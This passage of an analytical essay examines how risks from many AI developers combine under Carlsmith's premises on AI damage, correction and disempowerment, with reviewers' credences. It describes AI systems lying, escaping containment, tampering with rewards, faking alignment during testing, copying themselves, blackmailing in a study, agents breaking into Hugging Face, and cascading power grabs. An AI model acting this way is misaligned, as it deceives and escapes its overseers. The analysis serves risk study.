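|---|---|---|---|
| One actor at 65% | 65% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Ten independent actors at 10% each | 65% | 63% | 40% |
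| Nine careful actors at 3% each and one reckless actor at 54%, all independent | 65% | 44.5%, if it is the reckless one | 36% |
| Ten actors at 65% each who fail together | 65% | 65% | 32.5% |

If there is only one dangerous actor, regulators can concentrate on it and halve the total risk. With ten similar, independent actors, each with a 10% chance of failure, the same effort spent on one barely lowers the total risk, because there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine fails. The remedy in that case is a standard that applies to everyone, even if not everyone complies. If nine of the ten halve their risk and the last ignores the standard, the chance of at least one failure is 43%, compared with 40% if all ten comply.

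If one of the ten actors is reckless, a standard that it ignores achieves very little. If the nine careful actors halve their risk and the reckless one changes nothing, the total falls only from 65% to 60%. Persuading or stopping the reckless actor would lower the total more than any further effort by the others. When all ten share a fault, no actor can lower the total by becoming safer alone, and the useful step is to find a better alignment method and get everyone to use it.

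A forecaster who starts from the individual actors has the opposite problem. As with the boats, ten actors at 10% each can give a 65% chance of at least one failure if they fail independently, 10% if they all fail together, or something in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that nobody has learned how to align these systems, in which case all ten fail. Otherwise each fails independently with a chance of about 5.3%, so that each actor's overall risk is still 10%. The chance of at least one failure is then about 45%. To set the credence, the forecaster needs to know both how risky a typical actor is and how much the actors have in common.

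### Small failures reverse the effect of correlation

All of these figures depend on the assumption that one failure is enough. Carlsmith's wording doesn't require this assumption, and without it, correlation between failures can make the risk much higher.

Suppose the same ten actors each have a 10% chance of failing, but each failure does only $150 billion of damage, a little less than Hurricane Katrina did. At least seven must now fail for the total to pass $1 trillion. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about one in 110,000. If the actors always fail together, it is still 10%, because the ten failures add up to $1.5 trillion. In this example, sharing an alignment method could therefore raise the risk about ten-thousandfold, whereas it lowers the risk when a single failure would be enough to pass $1 trillion.

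So diversity among developers could help or hurt. Using several different approaches to alignment makes it more likely that at least one will go wrong, but less likely that most will go wrong together. Which effect matters more depends on how much damage one failure can do, which Carlsmith doesn't estimate.

The number of deployments matters in another way when failures are small and numerous. Imagine 10,000 independent deployments of APS systems before 2070, and suppose that each failure costs $5 billion. If each deployment has a 2.5% chance of failing, the expected total is about 250 failures and $1.25 trillion of damage, and the chance of passing the $1 trillion threshold is about 99.9%. If each has a 1.5% chance, the expected total is about 150 failures and $750 billion, and the chance of passing the threshold is less than one in 10,000. With this many deployments, whether the damage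 passes the threshold depends almost entirely on whether the average failure rate is above or below 2%.

In a world like this, a credence of 65% would mostly reflect uncertainty about that average. Any one company's behaviour would hardly matter, since making a single deployment perfectly safe would prevent only a fortieth of a failure on average. The general state of alignment research and testing would matter much more, because a modest improvement that reached everyone could lower the rate from 2.5% to 1.5%.

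## Correction: who does the correcting when the report says humanity

Once misaligned systems start doing damage, its extent depends on whether anyone stops them. Carlsmith discusses this in section 6 of his report, on correction. Correction is easy if, for example, a laboratory sees that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It is much harder if the system has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and left a copy of itself on each.

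Carlsmith asks whether "humanity's corrective efforts" will be enough to avert a catastrophe, and answers that they might well be, but he sees no guarantee. Who does the correcting differs between his examples, though a reader could easily take "humanity" for one agent with one plan. In the wallet example, a single laboratory does all the correcting, while in the other, the owners of every infected computer have to act, under many different governments.

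### One agent in some passages, many in others

Correction can follow the all-must rule, as with the villages behind the dyke, or a one-is-enough rule, as with the laboratories looking for a vaccine. Carlsmith doesn't use these terms, but most of his passages on correction fit one of the two rules. A few mention only one agent, so they fit neither.

| Passage | Who acts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory shuts down a system that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet (section 6) | One laboratory | One-is-enough |
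| "Humanity's corrective efforts" meet failures after deployment (section 6) | A single agent | None |
| Some actors keep scaling up and deploying despite widespread awareness of the problem (6.2) | Many actors | All-must |
| Recalls, laws, treaties and new safety standards follow a serious incident (6.4) | He doesn't say | Depends on the measure |
| Cautious actors pay for safer methods and fall behind (6.4) | Many competitors | All-must |
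| Catastrophe is avoidable "if we can get our act together" (6.4) | A single agent | None |
| "The multiplicity of actors" able to take such risks is one of the causes (6.4) | Many actors | All-must |
| "The world gets its act together" after a trillion dollars of damage (section 8) | A single agent | None |

Carlsmith treats humanity as a single agent when he poses the question or imagines things going well, and refers to many actors mostly when he explains how things go wrong.

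If humanity were one agent, it could fail to correct a dangerous system because it misjudged the danger, had no solution or moved too slowly. When there are many actors, correction can fail even if most of them judge the danger correctly. Carlsmith finds it plausible that, at some point, certain systems will stay in use even though nearly all reasonably responsible actors know that these systems are prone to misaligned power-seeking.

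### Stopping one system and preventing the next

In section 6.4, Carlsmith says that people must correct the problem and also prevent it from recurring. The number of actors affects these two tasks differently.

A single observer, such as the developer, a customer or a theft victim, is usually enough to notice that a system is misbehaving. Whoever controls the computers it runs on has to shut it down, and that may be one company, or thousands of owners if the system has spread. Preventing the next failure involves everyone who could build or deploy a similar system, including those who had no part in the last one.

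Carlsmith thinks an adequate response will probably have to deal with at least one of the three causes he names: the difficulty of aligning APS systems, the strong incentives to use them anyway, and the number of actors able to take the risk.

One developer could be enough to solve the technical problem. If a laboratory found a way to make aligned systems as cheap and capable as misaligned ones, and published it, other developers would have little reason to refuse it. It is harder for one actor to change the incentives, because a government's liability law binds only the companies it can reach. Reducing the number of actors requires someone who can keep the technology from the others, who will have reasons to resist.

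### Warning shots

Carlsmith expects people to see misaligned power-seeking first in comparatively weak systems, which are easier to stop and worse at predicting when they will get caught. He calls such episodes "warning shots". An early system might lie to people, break out of a contained environment, get access to resources without permission or tamper with its own reward. Researchers may also try to provoke this behaviour in settings they control.

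80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which leading models consistently took harmful actions, such as blackmail, when the only alternative was to fail at a task. A test like this harms no one, but people who doubt the danger can dismiss it as artificial, which they could not do with a real theft.

Carlsmith would rather have warning shots early, when the systems are easy to control and researchers have time to work on the problem. But the most worrying behaviour, acting aligned during testing while planning to seek power later, can't appear very early, because it requires a system to have a model of itself, its testers, and the difference between testing and deployment. He doesn't think false statements by GPT-3, the 2020 language model, qualify as a warning shot of this kind.

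Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't go on building systems that keep failing. Carlsmith thinks relying on this is overoptimistic. People may recognise a problem without being able to solve it, or may fix only the symptom. For example, if developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect.

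Warnings may also become rarer as systems get better at predicting which attempts to gain power will fail. People could then take the decline as proof that alignment had improved, or conclude that the early trouble came from a lack of intelligence. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that a system may need about as much understanding to see the benefits of power as to avoid getting caught. If so, the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen, even if capabilities grow gradually.

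A single decision-maker would face these problems as much as a divided world would. A unified humanity with one laboratory could still mistake a cosmetic fix for a real one. Carlsmith's remaining reason, however, depends on there being many actors. Some may continue after a clear warning because they see less risk or will accept more of it, which puts pressure on the careful ones.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that useful warnings arrive, people understand them, and a workable fix exists. If a single decision-maker then applies the fix 95% of the time, correction succeeds in about 67% of cases. If ten developers must each apply it, and each does so 95% of the time independently of the others, correction succeeds in about 42%. The numbers are invented, but they show that treating developers as a single "humanity" can greatly overstate the chance of correction, even when every developer is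 very reliable.

### Recalls, laws and treaties

Correction can stop a particular system, but it can also change the conditions in which people build the next one. Carlsmith calls this a corrective feedback loop. The recalls, laws and new standards that follow an incident change what developers believe, what they can gain and what they are allowed to do. Some of these measures are quick. For example, a company can decide to recall a product in a day. A frightening enough failure might even lead to worldwide bans on certain automated systems, which would have seemed out of the question before.

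Some history supports his view. Nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, though he suspects the reductions did more harm than good. He says that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear proliferation by 2021 than happened. People have also held back from cloning humans and from some kinds of genetic engineering, mainly for ethical reasons.

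These cases required different amounts of cooperation. A country can give up nuclear power whatever its neighbours do, because it bears most of the consequences itself. Nuclear proliferation has been limited but not prevented, and each new nuclear state adds to the danger without necessarily causing a catastrophe. Human cloning comes closest to a success under the all-must rule, but a country that declines to clone people doesn't fall behind militarily or economically. APS systems would be far more tempting, so restraint over cloning is weak evidence that people would show restraint over them.

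Carlsmith then describes several ways the loops could fail. If capabilities grow very rapidly, perhaps because AI systems do much of the research, there is less time to learn from each incident and more general upheaval. A small head start also matters more. If capabilities double every year, a developer three months ahead has systems about 19% more capable than its rivals'. If they double every month, its systems are eight times as capable, and the rivals may no longer be able to correct anything it does.

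The loops can also fail more slowly because of what Carlsmith calls the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost capability that comes with a safer method. Suppose four developers share a $100 billion market in proportion to their systems' capability, and the safe method reduces capability by 20%. Each developer's earnings then depend on whether it and the other three use the safe method.

| | It uses the safe method | It doesn't |
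|---|---|---|
| The other three use it | $25.0 billion | $29.4 billion |
| The other three don't | $21.1 billion | $25.0 billion |

The four developers earn the same whether they all use the safe method or all refuse it, but each earns more by refusing, whatever the others do. They are in a worse position than the two islanders building a sea wall, who each did best by matching the other, because a developer that is certain its rivals will use the safe method still gains $4.4 billion by refusing it.

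Laws could make the loop work by imposing a penalty with an expected cost above $4.4 billion, which would remove the temptation. But if one of the four operates where nobody enforces the penalty, it keeps its advantage. The others then have to accept a smaller market share or press their own governments to weaken the rule.

The tax discourages prevention and also weakens defence. People who use aligned systems to detect or fight misaligned ones have less capable tools than they might have had, which makes it harder to contain the systems that reckless actors release.

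Some misaligned systems may behave well long after deployment because openly seeking power isn't yet worth the risk. That could change if other misaligned systems cause enough disruption. People might correct ten failures in a row and think the process was working, while systems that had never misbehaved were waiting for a failure disruptive enough to exploit.

### The comparison with climate change

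Carlsmith uses climate change to show that clear warnings may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments began to give it attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote the report more than thirty years later. He blames this partly on "the multiplicity of relevant actors", some of whom deny the evidence, and partly on the incentives of those who do the harm. He admits many differences, notably that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source, but still finds the comparison sobering.

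According to the table in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one of the two anonymous reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team, thought the comparison misleading because many more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. The reviewer was also optimistic that warning shots and feedback loops would prevent high-impact failures, and gave premise four a probability of 10%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%.

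The number of actors makes a large difference when every one of them must hold back. If each actor independently has a 90% chance of holding back, three actors all hold back 73% of the time, but fifty all do so only about 0.5% of the time. Three companies can also meet and inspect each other's work, which the world's drivers, farmers and power station operators cannot.

But emissions follow the total rule, so partial cooperation achieves a lot. If the countries responsible for 90% of emissions stopped emitting, yearly emissions would fall by 90%, even if the rest did nothing. If nine out of ten AI developers stop, the tenth may still build a system that does most of the possible damage. There are fewer actors to persuade than with climate, but a single refusal can matter much more. The reviewer's objection is therefore strongest if no single system can do enormous harm, because then stopping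 nine out of ten developers would remove most of the danger.

It also depends on who counts as an actor. Few organisations may be able to train an APS system, but many more could use one, and a leaked or sold copy can reach people who could never have built it. Carlsmith also expects the number of builders to grow unless someone works to prevent it. The objection is strongest in the early years, which is another reason to want warnings early.

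### Many powers as a safeguard

Leopold Aschenbrenner disagrees that more actors mean more ways for correction to fail. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he calls correction "a lot easier than the report presumes". He sees human society as flawed individuals, groups and nations that keep each other in check by competing. One of his examples of a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent is China, which has 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He worries about China but notes that other powers constrain it. He says Amazon also has great power and aims that differ from humanity's, yet society more or less keeps it in line. He expects society to constrain a misaligned AI system in the same way.

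He pictures the system emerging in a world already full of other capable AI, much of it narrow and under human control. Defenders would use it to block hacking and counter disinformation, and rival countries would have military systems built to fight each other. If a misaligned system still started causing serious harm, a strong state could cut off its computing power. He imagines missiles destroying data centres and the US Navy intercepting shipments of chips. This is close to the one-is-enough rule, because the more powers there are, the better the chance that one of them can act.

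He also doubts that competition makes everyone reckless. He points out that US regulators halted the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects. He adds that no country ran human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, in 2020, though he thinks they could have brought the vaccine forward by six months or more and given the country that ran them a huge advantage. If caution is correlated across countries because their regulators share the same habits, universal restraint under the all-must rule is much more likely than the multiplication above implies. Carlsmith accepted that the point was helpful, but replied that gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, seems to show the opposite tendency.

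In other replies in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways people could stay competitive with misaligned systems. They might build equally capable aligned APS systems, which he thinks would be excellent if possible. Or they might rely on other advantages, such as narrow AI tools, better cybersecurity, control of computing power and existing military strength. He considers these a temporary fix at best, because the misaligned systems would keep getting more capable.

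He also thinks Aschenbrenner makes control of computing power look too easy. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a trained system may not need much to be dangerous. The states able to intervene might not be sure anything was wrong, or might be unwilling to accept the political or military consequences of a strike. There could be too many projects to stop, and some might be running inside governments. A country could intercept a shipment of chips on its own authority, but bombing a data centre in another nuclear state would risk a war. So one power can make the correction alone only if it knows where to act, is still strong enough, and can bear the consequences.

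Aschenbrenner imagines a frightening incident that defenders contain, followed by a moratorium during which people use narrower AI to solve alignment. Carlsmith agrees that weaker systems might help in this way, but he calls a global moratorium "a big coordination ask". The system that caused the incident would have to be dangerous enough to frighten the whole world into giving up a profitable industry, but not dangerous enough to succeed, and the range between the two may be narrow.

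Carlsmith also suspects that Aschenbrenner assumes people will correct every grab for power short of world takeover. Carlsmith thinks a system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money might become just one more problem the world is dealing with. He does take comfort from one part of the many-powers picture, because while misaligned systems are not yet overwhelmingly powerful, he expects them to bargain with people in complicated ways rather than form a single alliance against humanity.

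Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, was much more pessimistic. According to Carlsmith's summary in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo said that a lot of optimism depends on or correlates with warning shots, and that there are many ways not to get suitable ones. He also doubted that civilisation would respond adequately. He gave 90% to premise four and 95% to premise five, so the chance that both hold if the first three premises do is about 86%. The same calculation gives 13% for Aschenbrenner, who accepted Carlsmith's 65% for premise four but gave 20% to premise five, and 26% for Carlsmith.

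The anonymous engineer's estimate of 9% is close to Aschenbrenner's, but the engineer reaches it differently, by giving premise four 10% and premise five 90%. Both expect people to prevent a takeover. The engineer expects people to act before the damage reaches a trillion dollars, which lowers the estimate for premise four because that premise already includes some correction. If they fail, the engineer expects a takeover. Aschenbrenner expects trillion-dollar failures to happen quite often and people to recover from them.

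Kokotajlo later gave a reason to doubt that many powers will exist. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AI systems. In effect, about ten minds would decide almost everything, and he said nobody yet knows how to specify what those minds value. The engineer also expected few actors, but here the rivals that Aschenbrenner relies on may have handed much of their judgement to the same few models. A handful of companies would find it easier to agree on a pause, but if they failed to agree, there might be no one else able to check their systems.

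### How the work might divide in a single incident

In an invented case, a trading firm rents a system from one of the four developers in the example above. The system hacks into a supplier's computers, copies itself there and starts moving money into an account of its own. It does $200 million of damage, one five-thousandth of the threshold in premise four.

The supplier's bank notices first because the payments look odd. Containing the system then requires both the developer and the supplier to act, so the all-must rule applies even with only one copy loose. The developer can cut off the trading firm's access, but only the supplier can wipe the copy from its own machines, and it may delay to avoid losing a week of business.

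The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. The company disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had traced the attack. On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). "One is enough" was a fair description of this incident, since one company could report the break-in and another could contain the agents.

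A regulator could remove the disadvantage by ordering all four companies to pause, but the order would bind only those within its jurisdiction. If one of them is abroad, a second government would have to agree to a pause in response to a loss that fell on another country's citizens.

The companies involved may also prefer to keep quiet. If the developer pays the supplier's losses in a private settlement, the other developers and their governments may never hear about the incident, and the feedback loop that Carlsmith describes can't start.

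## Premise five: many AI systems on one side, humanity as a whole on the other

If nobody stops the systems that cause the damage in premise four, they may permanently take power away from people. Carlsmith gives this a 40% chance if the first four premises hold. His abstract says that "this problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity", which could describe a single failure growing until it covers the world. But in the introduction he writes that "some of this power-seeking will scale (in aggregate)" until it has permanently disempowered "∼all of humanity".

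The longer wording is easier to satisfy. Most of the misaligned systems can fail, as long as some succeed. Each successful system can hold only a small share of the power, because Carlsmith counts their combined effect, as he does with the damage in premise four. The premise can also be true if a few people keep some influence, such as a remote community that the systems leave alone.

Power is harder to add up than dollars, though. Suppose 200 misaligned systems each control 0.3% of the world economy, or 60% between them. If their goals all differ, people with the other 40% may still be the largest bloc and get their way on most questions. If the 200 systems hold 99%, people have little left to bargain with, whether or not the systems cooperate. People can also regain lost power, whereas a trillion dollars of damage still counts toward the total whatever happens next. A forecaster therefore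 has to judge whether the loss of power is permanent, which means considering what happens after 2070.

### No single AI system has to win

Writers on AI risk call a world "unipolar" if one agent dominates it and "multipolar" if several agents have comparable power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "unipolar" in 2014 for a future in which a single AI system takes over. Carlsmith thinks the danger is broader, because people can lose their power to many competing systems as well as to one.

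He compares this with the position of chimpanzees today. No person or government rules the world, and countries compete and go to war, but chimpanzees have no say in any of it. Two timber companies competing for a forest may restrain each other, but the chimpanzees living there lose their home whichever company wins.

Carlsmith puts limited weight on the chimpanzee analogy. Earlier in the report, he notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of the process that produces AI systems.

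Leopold Aschenbrenner is optimistic that a misaligned AI system would be corrected, because he expects rival powers to restrain it as they restrain each other. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith replies by imagining a world full of very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems are evenly matched and hold each other in check, so none of them takes over, but no human institution can compete with any of them and the world ends up organised around clicks. Carlsmith says that to be reassured by a multipolar world, one also has to show that "realistically-coordinated humans + their controllable tools remain competitive".

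Carlsmith calls the human position "tenuous" if basically all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways, and those systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. He says this would be true however quickly the systems had developed.

One reckless company is enough to make premise four true, but the condition about the most capable systems is much harder to meet. Suppose ten companies run those systems, and each has a 65% chance of having a misaligned one. If the chances are independent, all ten are misaligned only about 1% of the time. If all ten use the same alignment method, and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them, the chance is 65%. Carlsmith expects a shared cause like this, and his concern about a multipolar takeover depends heavily on it.

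The condition about growth depends on what "control" means. Machines already do most of the work in many factories, but the owners decide what to make and can switch the machines off. Carlsmith's worry applies when AI systems make those decisions too. Even then, he does not say that people have lost.

Carlsmith also allows for the unipolar case. In his replies to Aschenbrenner, he says that an actor with a realistic lead, including an AI system, might turn that lead into lasting dominance. Anyone who believes this has to explain why no country or company has done so already. He thinks the explanation could be more powerful technology, faster change and a long-run tendency for power to centralise. His 40% estimate covers takeovers by one system and by many, without separate figures for each.

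### How one system's failure can encourage another

Aschenbrenner finds it hard to believe that American and Chinese military systems, built to fight each other, would end up working together against people. Carlsmith answers that they wouldn't have to work together.

AI systems can affect one another even without communicating. Carlsmith notes that disruption caused by some systems can make an open attempt to gain power worth the risk for others that had been behaving well.

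An invented example shows how quickly this could spread. Four misaligned systems value success differently, so the first will act once an attempt has more than a 5% chance of working, the second above 7%, the third above 9% and the fourth above 11%. In normal times the chance is 4%, so none of them acts. Each failure that people are busy dealing with raises the chance by two percentage points.

Then a fifth system makes a clumsy attempt to gain power, and the chance rises to 6%. The system with the 5% threshold acts, which raises the chance to 8% and prompts the next system to act, and so on until all four have acted. If the system with the 5% threshold had been aligned, the chance would have stayed at 6% and the other three would have kept behaving well.

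A forecaster who examined the four systems separately would have found nothing wrong with any of their records. The fifth system's attempt might have done very little damage by itself, but dealing with it quickly would have been worth far more than that damage.

### Sharing power

Carlsmith mostly assumes that people won't let AI systems keep power they gained against their designers' wishes. But in a multipolar world, people may be unable to take that power back, or unwilling to accept the damage from doing so. A system might have made so many backup copies that removing them would require shutting down the internet. Another might control weapons that would make continued fighting too destructive.

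People might then reach a compromise, or confine the systems to some part of the world or the economy. Premise five would be false as long as people kept a real share of the power. Carlsmith doubts such an arrangement would be stable, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and plenty of opportunities to do so.

The 2070 deadline makes these cases look better than they are. Suppose a compromise begins in 2050 and has a 20% chance of collapsing in each decade. It would survive to 2070 in 64% of cases, which a forecaster would count as successes, but to 2150 in only about 11%.

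Carlsmith says that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path, especially if the systems are conscious and cooperative, provided that people choose it knowingly. His argument is about systems that force people to share power.

### Who belongs to humanity

Carlsmith explicitly allows for many AI systems but treats all people as one group. If misaligned systems permanently took over three countries with 500 million inhabitants while the rest of the world contained the threat, that would be one of the worst events in history. Premise five would still be false, because most of humanity would have kept its power.

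How people divide power among themselves doesn't affect the premise either. If a general used obedient AI systems to seize control of the world, billions of people could lose as much power as they would to a misaligned system. Carlsmith leaves this out of his estimate, along with other cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people, because the systems would be doing what the general wanted, though it would count if they later turned on him.

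Carlsmith also puts countries and corporations on the human side, because people are a central part of them, though he doesn't assume they are harmless. He adds that human abilities and values still constrain a corporation in ways that wouldn't apply to one without people. He doesn't say at what point a company that hands more and more of its decisions to AI stops counting as human.

### Critch's production web

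In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted on 31 March 2021 with input from Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Andrew Critch tells a story about companies that pass this point gradually. In the story, software companies sell AI assistants that turn out to be able to do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use them fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with each other and, with the help of robot factories, come to need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls them the "production web".

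For a long time people benefit from cheap goods, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and it is hard to bring a case against businesses that keep lowering prices. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, everyone depends on the companies' facilities, which are also well defended. Eventually arable land, drinking water or oxygen runs out.

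In one of Critch's variations, the engineers lose their jobs before the managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax theirs. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce pushes events in the same direction, whoever takes each step.

He compares this with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave it. In the same way, he argues, aligning or shutting down one AI system or company won't be enough, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. He wants people to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. He also wants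 individual AI systems to have strong preferences against human extinction, and thinks both measures are arguably necessary.

In a 2020 paper, Critch and David Krueger sort cases by whether one person or many people delegate to one AI system or many. Critch wants to focus on many people with many systems. Carlsmith disagrees only in a footnote, where he says he won't argue the point.

Carlsmith's and Critch's views are closer than this suggests. In Critch's production web, each company pursues faulty objectives acquired in training, and no single company dominates. If the systems running the companies counted as APS systems seeking power, the story would be a multipolar example of premise five. Carlsmith and Critch disagree about how much it would help to align each system with its designers.

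One reply to Critch's stories supports Carlsmith. A company whose AI really served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade in the same network, but would have no reason to use its wealth against them.

That reply is weaker when the costs fall on other people. Suppose there are 100 companies, each owned by a different 1% of the population. Each can earn its owners $10 billion by draining water supplies, at a cost of $50 billion spread evenly over everyone. The owners of any one company lose only $0.5 billion from its own draining, so an AI system aligned with them goes ahead. If all 100 companies do this, each group of owners gains $10 billion and loses $50 billion, even though every system has done what its owners wanted.

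Critch appears to give such cases a lot of weight. The Future of Life Institute's interview with him, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, has a chapter titled "Existential risk is most likely to obtain through externalities". Carlsmith also worries about externalities, but as a reason people deploy misaligned systems. No system in the water example is misaligned, so his estimate would leave the disaster out.

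The estimate would also leave out Critch's story of a "flash war", in which two countries set up systems to retaliate automatically against an attack. One system malfunctions and the war kills everyone, though neither system was seeking power. In a second version, human operators decide whether to retaliate, and a false alarm leads to the same result.

*Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, an account of Critch and Krueger's paper, warns that progress on the simpler problem of aligning one system with one person could speed up deployment. Many people could then be using many systems before anyone had prepared for that harder problem.

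In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, from November 2020, Critch gave preference learning, which teaches a system what a person wants, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. He gave 2 to training many AI agents together and 4 to work on stopping a single system from causing unwanted side effects, so he didn't simply favour research with many systems. He called the scores entirely subjective.

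### The balance between aligned and misaligned systems

According to Carlsmith's summary of the reviews, Ben Levinstein, another reviewer, wanted more discussion of the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems. He wasn't more optimistic than Carlsmith at this stage of the argument, since he gave premise five a 50% probability.

Carlsmith says that whether a system gains power depends on the opposition it meets as well as its own capabilities. He expects the world to have much better defences than it did in 2021, including specialised AI tools and systems that behave as intended in at least some contexts. But he doesn't estimate how much of the world's AI capability would be on the human side, or whether that share would grow or shrink.

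A small difference in growth rates could decide which side ends up with more capability. Suppose aligned systems start with 80% of the world's AI capability. Misaligned systems improve by 50% a year and aligned ones by 40%, because safer methods slow their progress. The two sides are equal after about 20 years, and after 40 years the aligned systems have only about 20%. If both improve at the same rate, the aligned systems keep their 80% indefinitely. An estimate based only on the starting shares would assign both cases the same risk.

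People could also try to use misaligned systems against each other. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another. Carlsmith answers in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that controlling that system is much like the original alignment problem. Anyone who wants it to win also has a reason to give it more resources and autonomy, which makes it more dangerous afterwards. Carlsmith is more hopeful about rewarding a system for truthfully exposing another's deception, but considers this a temporary fix at best.

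Levinstein also asked about human advantages that don't come from intelligence. In a footnote to his report, Carlsmith mentions that the world's infrastructure mainly serves human needs. He also lists several advantages of AI systems. They can keep backup copies of themselves, biological weapons don't harm them, and they may have no "return address", meaning no known location that an enemy could threaten to deter them. Deterrence is even harder when there are many systems, because people would first have to work out which one had attacked.

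Levinstein also said that people might give AI systems power voluntarily. Carlsmith, in his replies to Aschenbrenner, said he expected systems to take much of it. The distinction affects what the premise covers. If a government hands its courts and army to a system that never sought control of them, that is not misaligned power-seeking, though citizens may find the power as hard to get back as if the system had seized it.

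Carlsmith's case that the balance of power could turn against humanity also depends on planning and strategic awareness giving APS systems an advantage in fields such as science, persuasion and business. He finds this highly plausible but not guaranteed, and says it would be very reassuring if it were false, because people could then compete with APS systems using simpler tools that don't seek power.

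### One credence, three ways to correct

Carlsmith explains the 40% in three sentences. A trillion dollars of damage is very different from the disempowerment of humanity, and he doesn't think the first must lead to the second, especially if AI capabilities grow slowly. But a world that has suffered so much damage is already in serious trouble, and though it might still "get its act together", this is far from certain.

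A 40% chance of disempowerment leaves a 60% chance that people avoid it. As an illustration that isn't in Carlsmith's report, suppose this depends entirely on whether they correct the problem. Humanity might act as one and succeed 60% of the time, or five responders, such as major governments, might act independently. If all five must succeed, each needs to be about 90% reliable, since 0.9⁵ is about 59%. If one success is enough, each needs to be only about 17% reliable, since 1 − 0.83⁵ is about 60%.

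All three accounts give the same credence today, but they diverge as soon as circumstances change.

| How correction works | Success with five independent responders | With ten independent responders | With five that always succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity acts as one, 60% reliable | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| All must succeed, 90% each | 59% | 35% | 90% |
| One is enough, about 17% each | 60% | 84% | 17% |

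Doubling the number of responders raises the chance of disempowerment from about 40% to 65% if all must succeed, and lowers it to 16% if one is enough. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the total risk becomes about 8% or about 2%, compared with his 5%. Sharing information and methods would help five governments that must all succeed, because they would be less likely to make separate mistakes. If one success is enough, sharing could hurt by removing the variety that gives them several chances.

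Carlsmith's reasons don't favour any of these accounts. The gap between a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment is the same whether there is one responder or five, and so is the benefit of having more time. When he writes of the world getting its act together, he could mean a joint response by every government or a successful response by a single country.

The wording "∼all of humanity" gives some support to the one-is-enough rule. If four of the five governments lose control and the fifth keeps its independence, most people may have lost their power, but a large, well-organised group has not, which could make the premise false.

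The fifth country would also have to keep up with the others. Suppose it has 20% of the world's output and grows by 3% a year, while misaligned systems elsewhere increase the other countries' output by 15% a year. After 20 years its share is less than 3%, even if nobody attacks it.

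## How reviewers, forecasters and later summaries read the report

Twelve of the outside readers who reviewed Carlsmith's draft for Open Philanthropy agreed to publish their comments and probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. The twelve are Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Nanda and the anonymous software engineer; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment; the philosophers Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace; and an anonymous academic computer scientist.

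Most reviewers filled in the same questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Its versions of premises four and five kept the words "some", "collectively" and "in aggregate", so the reviewers were reading about the combined effect of many systems when they chose their numbers. None of the questions dealt with how they had combined the actors behind those systems, so that has to be worked out from the reasons they gave.

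### Twelve answers to the same two premises

The fourth column multiplies each reviewer's credences in premises four and five, which gives the chance of disempowerment if the first three premises hold.

| Reviewer | Premise four | Premise five | Both | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% | More than 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
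| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | More than 80% | Far below 1% | Below 1% | Less than 0.001% |
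| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |

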